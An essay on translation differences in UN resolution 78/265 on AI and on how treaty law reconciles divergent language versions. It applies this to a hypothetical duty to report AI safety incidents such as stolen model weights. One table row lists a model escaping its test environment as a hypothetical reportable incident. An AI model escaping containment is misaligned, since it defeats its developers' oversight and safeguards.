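In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote. The United States introduced it, according to the United Nations. The table compares the words for "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" in five of the UN's six official languages. The English and French words come from the draft that the Assembly adopted.

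| Language | Safe | Secure | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | *sûrs* | *sécurisés* (made secure) | *dignes de confiance* (worthy of trust) |
| Russian | *bezopasnykh* (safe or secure) | *zashchishchennykh* (protected) | *nadezhnykh* (reliable) |
| Chinese | *anquan* (safe or secure) | *kekao* (reliable) | *zhide xinlai* (worthy of trust) |
| Spanish, draft | *seguros* (safe or secure) | *protegidos* (protected) | *fiables* (reliable) |
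| Spanish, adopted | *seguros* (safe or secure) | no separate word | *fiables* (reliable) |

The French words for "safe" and "secure" in the UN General Assembly's *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* (2024) are the closest to the English. The Russian version also keeps a separate idea of protection. The Chinese version translates "secure" as *kekao*, which can also describe a bridge or a colleague and does not suggest an attacker. The same paragraph uses *kekao* for "reliable" too, so it does not distinguish secure systems from reliable ones.

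The Spanish translators dropped *protegidos* from the title of the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI between the draft and the adopted text. The draft is titled *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), and the adopted text is titled *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024). Perhaps the translators thought *seguros* already covered both "safe" and "secure". The Argentine researcher Ariel Vercelli still cites the adopted resolution by the draft's title.

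The resolution explains "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as non-military systems with qualities such as being human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and "privacy preserving". The list does not include resistance to theft or attack in any of the five languages, so it does not clarify what "secure" means.

The distinction is even less clear in the nouns. The Chinese text again uses *anquan* for both "artificial intelligence systems security" and "online safety", although it uses *kekao* for "secure". The Spanish text uses *seguridad* for both phrases, and the French uses *sécurité*, although French has a second noun. The Russian text translates "safeguards" as measures of *bezopasnost*, even where they are meant to protect copyright.

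### Oversight, control and compute

Other important AI terms also changed in translation. The resolution encourages "human oversight" of automated decisions, which the Chinese, Russian and Spanish translators translated as human supervision. The French draft uses *contrôle humain*. *Contrôle* can mean checking something, as in a passport check, or having power over it, and the same paragraph of the draft also uses it for "testing". If a treaty required human oversight of medical AI and the stricter "human control" of weapons, a French text that used *contrôle humain* for both would lose the difference.

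The resolution also asks states to help developing countries "harness data and compute resources". The Russian text refers instead to the use of data and the *calculation* of resources, apparently because the translator read "compute" as a verb. The French and Spanish texts refer to "computer resources", which could include ordinary office machines. These differences do little harm in a resolution on development, but they would matter more in a treaty that based its main limit on training compute.

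Another change affects which systems the resolution covers. In English, the Assembly calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with "international human rights law". The adopted Spanish text has only *derecho internacional* (international law), which also includes trade and arms control. Spanish-speaking governments have no binding duty under the resolution, but in a treaty ban, the Spanish wording would appear to prohibit more systems than the other language versions.

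### What Article 33 requires

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to read a treaty that the parties have authenticated in several languages:

1. Each authentic text has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one text prevails if they diverge.
2. The reader presumes that the terms have the same meaning in every authentic text.
3. If a comparison shows a difference, the reader first tries to remove it by the usual means, such as context and the negotiating record.
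4. If a difference remains, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

The third step means that a reader who finds a difference in wording cannot turn straight to the treaty's purpose. A translation that the parties have not authenticated does not have the same authority as the authenticated texts, even if a government publishes it.

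The International Court of Justice applied these rules in the *LaGrand* case of 2001. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them of their right to contact their consulate, and it executed Karl in February 1999. Germany then sued the United States. On 3 March the Court issued an order that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to stop Walter's execution until the Court had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that day.

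Germany argued that the order had been binding. The English text of Article 41 of the Court's Statute lets the Court "indicate" provisional measures that "ought to be taken". The United States argued that drafters who wanted a binding power would have written "order" and "must" or "shall". But the French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The two texts were equally authentic, and the Statute had no rule for choosing between them.

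The Court therefore looked for the meaning that best reconciled them. The Statute is meant to let the Court settle disputes through binding decisions, and a state could defeat that purpose by destroying the rights in dispute before judgment, so the Court concluded that its provisional measures are binding. The drafters had preferred "indicate" partly because the Court could not enforce an order, but the Court held that an order can be binding without being enforceable.

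The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but this did not affect the result because the Court treated the rule on reconciling texts as customary law. In 2005 the United States withdrew from the protocol that had let Germany bring the case, so another government could not sue it on that basis today.

Reconciling two language versions of a text can also narrow a term. In *Mavrommatis* (1924), the Permanent Court of International Justice compared "public control" in the Mandate for Palestine with the French *contrôle public*, which seemed wider. The Court chose the narrower meaning because it fitted both versions. The International Law Commission later declined to make this a general rule, but a government that wanted a narrow reading of "AI safety" could still cite the case.

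### What divergence has cost

Security Council resolution 242 of 1967 calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version has *des territoires occupés*, which reads most naturally as "from *the* occupied territories". Israel has relied on the absence of "the" in the English version to argue that it need not leave all the territories. Arab states have relied on the French version and on the preamble, which stresses the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war".

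The British and American diplomats who negotiated the wording later confirmed that the omission in English was deliberate. Translators could not preserve it in Russian or Chinese, which have no articles. The resolution is not a treaty, so Article 33 applies at most by analogy. Nearly sixty years later, the parties still disagree about the word. Better wording would not have ended the underlying conflict, but the two versions gave each side an official text to quote.

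In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia made promises to Ukraine as it gave up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads left from the Soviet Union. The English title refers to "security assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that normally mean "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the agreement, has said that the Americans insisted on "assurances" because a guarantee suggested a duty to fight, like the one they had to NATO allies. They also had the other side confirm that the Russian and Ukrainian words carried the English meaning.

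All three texts commit the signatories to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, so Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion in 2022 contradicted them all. None contains a promise to send troops. The different words therefore probably changed no one's legal duties. But many Ukrainians had understood the memorandum as a promise of protection, and Ukraine has since demanded binding guarantees. A government that halted its largest AI project in return for "assurances" could be disappointed in the same way.

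### Would a stolen model be a safety incident?

Suppose an AI treaty requires each party to report "serious AI safety incidents" to the others, and the Chinese text has *anquan shijian* for "safety incidents". A spy then copies the parameters of System E, the unreleased model. (Engineers often call these parameters weights.)

On a narrow reading of the English, E's government has nothing to report, because the model did not malfunction and no one has been hurt. On a broader reading, the theft is a safety incident because the thief can now run a dangerous model without its developer's safeguards. American legislators have used "safety" this broadly. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes the theft of model weights, but only if it results in death or injury. New York's original RAISE Act included any theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm.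 But E's government could answer that both states needed a special definition because the ordinary meaning did not cover theft.

The Chinese text is easier to apply because *anquan shijian* is a normal phrase for a security incident such as a data breach. *Shijian* means an event or incident, while *shigu* means an accident, and the Chinese version of resolution 78/265 uses both words in these senses. If the translator had chosen *anquan shigu* instead, the theft would probably fall outside the Chinese text too.

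| Event | English "safety incident" | Chinese *anquan shijian* |
|---|---|---|
| System E escapes its test environment | Covered | Covered |
| An employee publishes E's parameters by mistake | Probably covered | Covered |
| A spy copies E's parameters | Doubtful | Covered |
| Criminals use System C to shut down a hospital | Doubtful | Covered |
| System C produces political propaganda on a large scale | Probably not covered | Arguably covered |

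The last row is in the table because China's 2024 framework also counts threats that AI-generated content poses to national and ideological security as *anquan* risks. The United States would be very unlikely to accept a duty to report such threats.

Under Article 33, a tribunal would start by presuming that "safety" and *anquan* mean the same thing. The broad meaning of "safety" would match the Chinese, while the narrow one would be common to both texts, as in *Mavrommatis*. Context might decide between the two meanings. If another article dealt with "AI security", the English text would suggest that theft belonged there. If none did, the purpose of preventing large-scale harm would favour reporting thefts, since other states cannot prepare for a stolen model they do not know about.

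E's government could reasonably reply that it never agreed to tell a rival that its best model had been stolen, particularly if that rival was the main suspect. If the theft were from a Chinese laboratory, China might make the same argument, relying on the English text rather than the Chinese one. Without a tribunal, either government could choose the version that did not require it to report the theft.

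### Drafting remedies

The parties could define the term in every authentic language. For example, the English text could define "AI safety incident" as an event that creates a serious risk of large-scale harm, "whether it is accidental or deliberate". The Chinese text would need the same definition, plus an exclusion for published opinions and other content if the parties did not want these reported. A definition makes the choice between "safety" and "security" much less important, but translating it can introduce new differences.

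As with the nuclear conventions, a list of reportable events, like the one suggested earlier for the US–China incident channel, would also be easier to translate than abstract nouns. To settle the case of System E, the list would have to include the theft or accidental publication of a covered model's parameters.

The parties could also agree that one text prevails. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel has Arabic, English and Hebrew texts, and the English text prevails if they diverge. This worked partly because English was neither side's national language. The United States and China would find it harder to agree on a prevailing text. The English text of their communiqué establishing diplomatic relations, which took effect in 1979, repeats the "acknowledges" of the Shanghai Communiqué, but the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognises". American officials said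 they regarded the English text as binding.

Before signature, a second translator could translate each text back into English without seeing the original. This would probably have caught "the calculation of resources" in the Russian resolution. After signature, Article 79 of the Vienna Convention lets states correct a mismatch between authentic texts, but only if they agree that it needs correcting. They could easily fix a mistranslation of "compute" this way, but a state that had used the narrow meaning of "safety" to keep a theft secret could refuse the correction.
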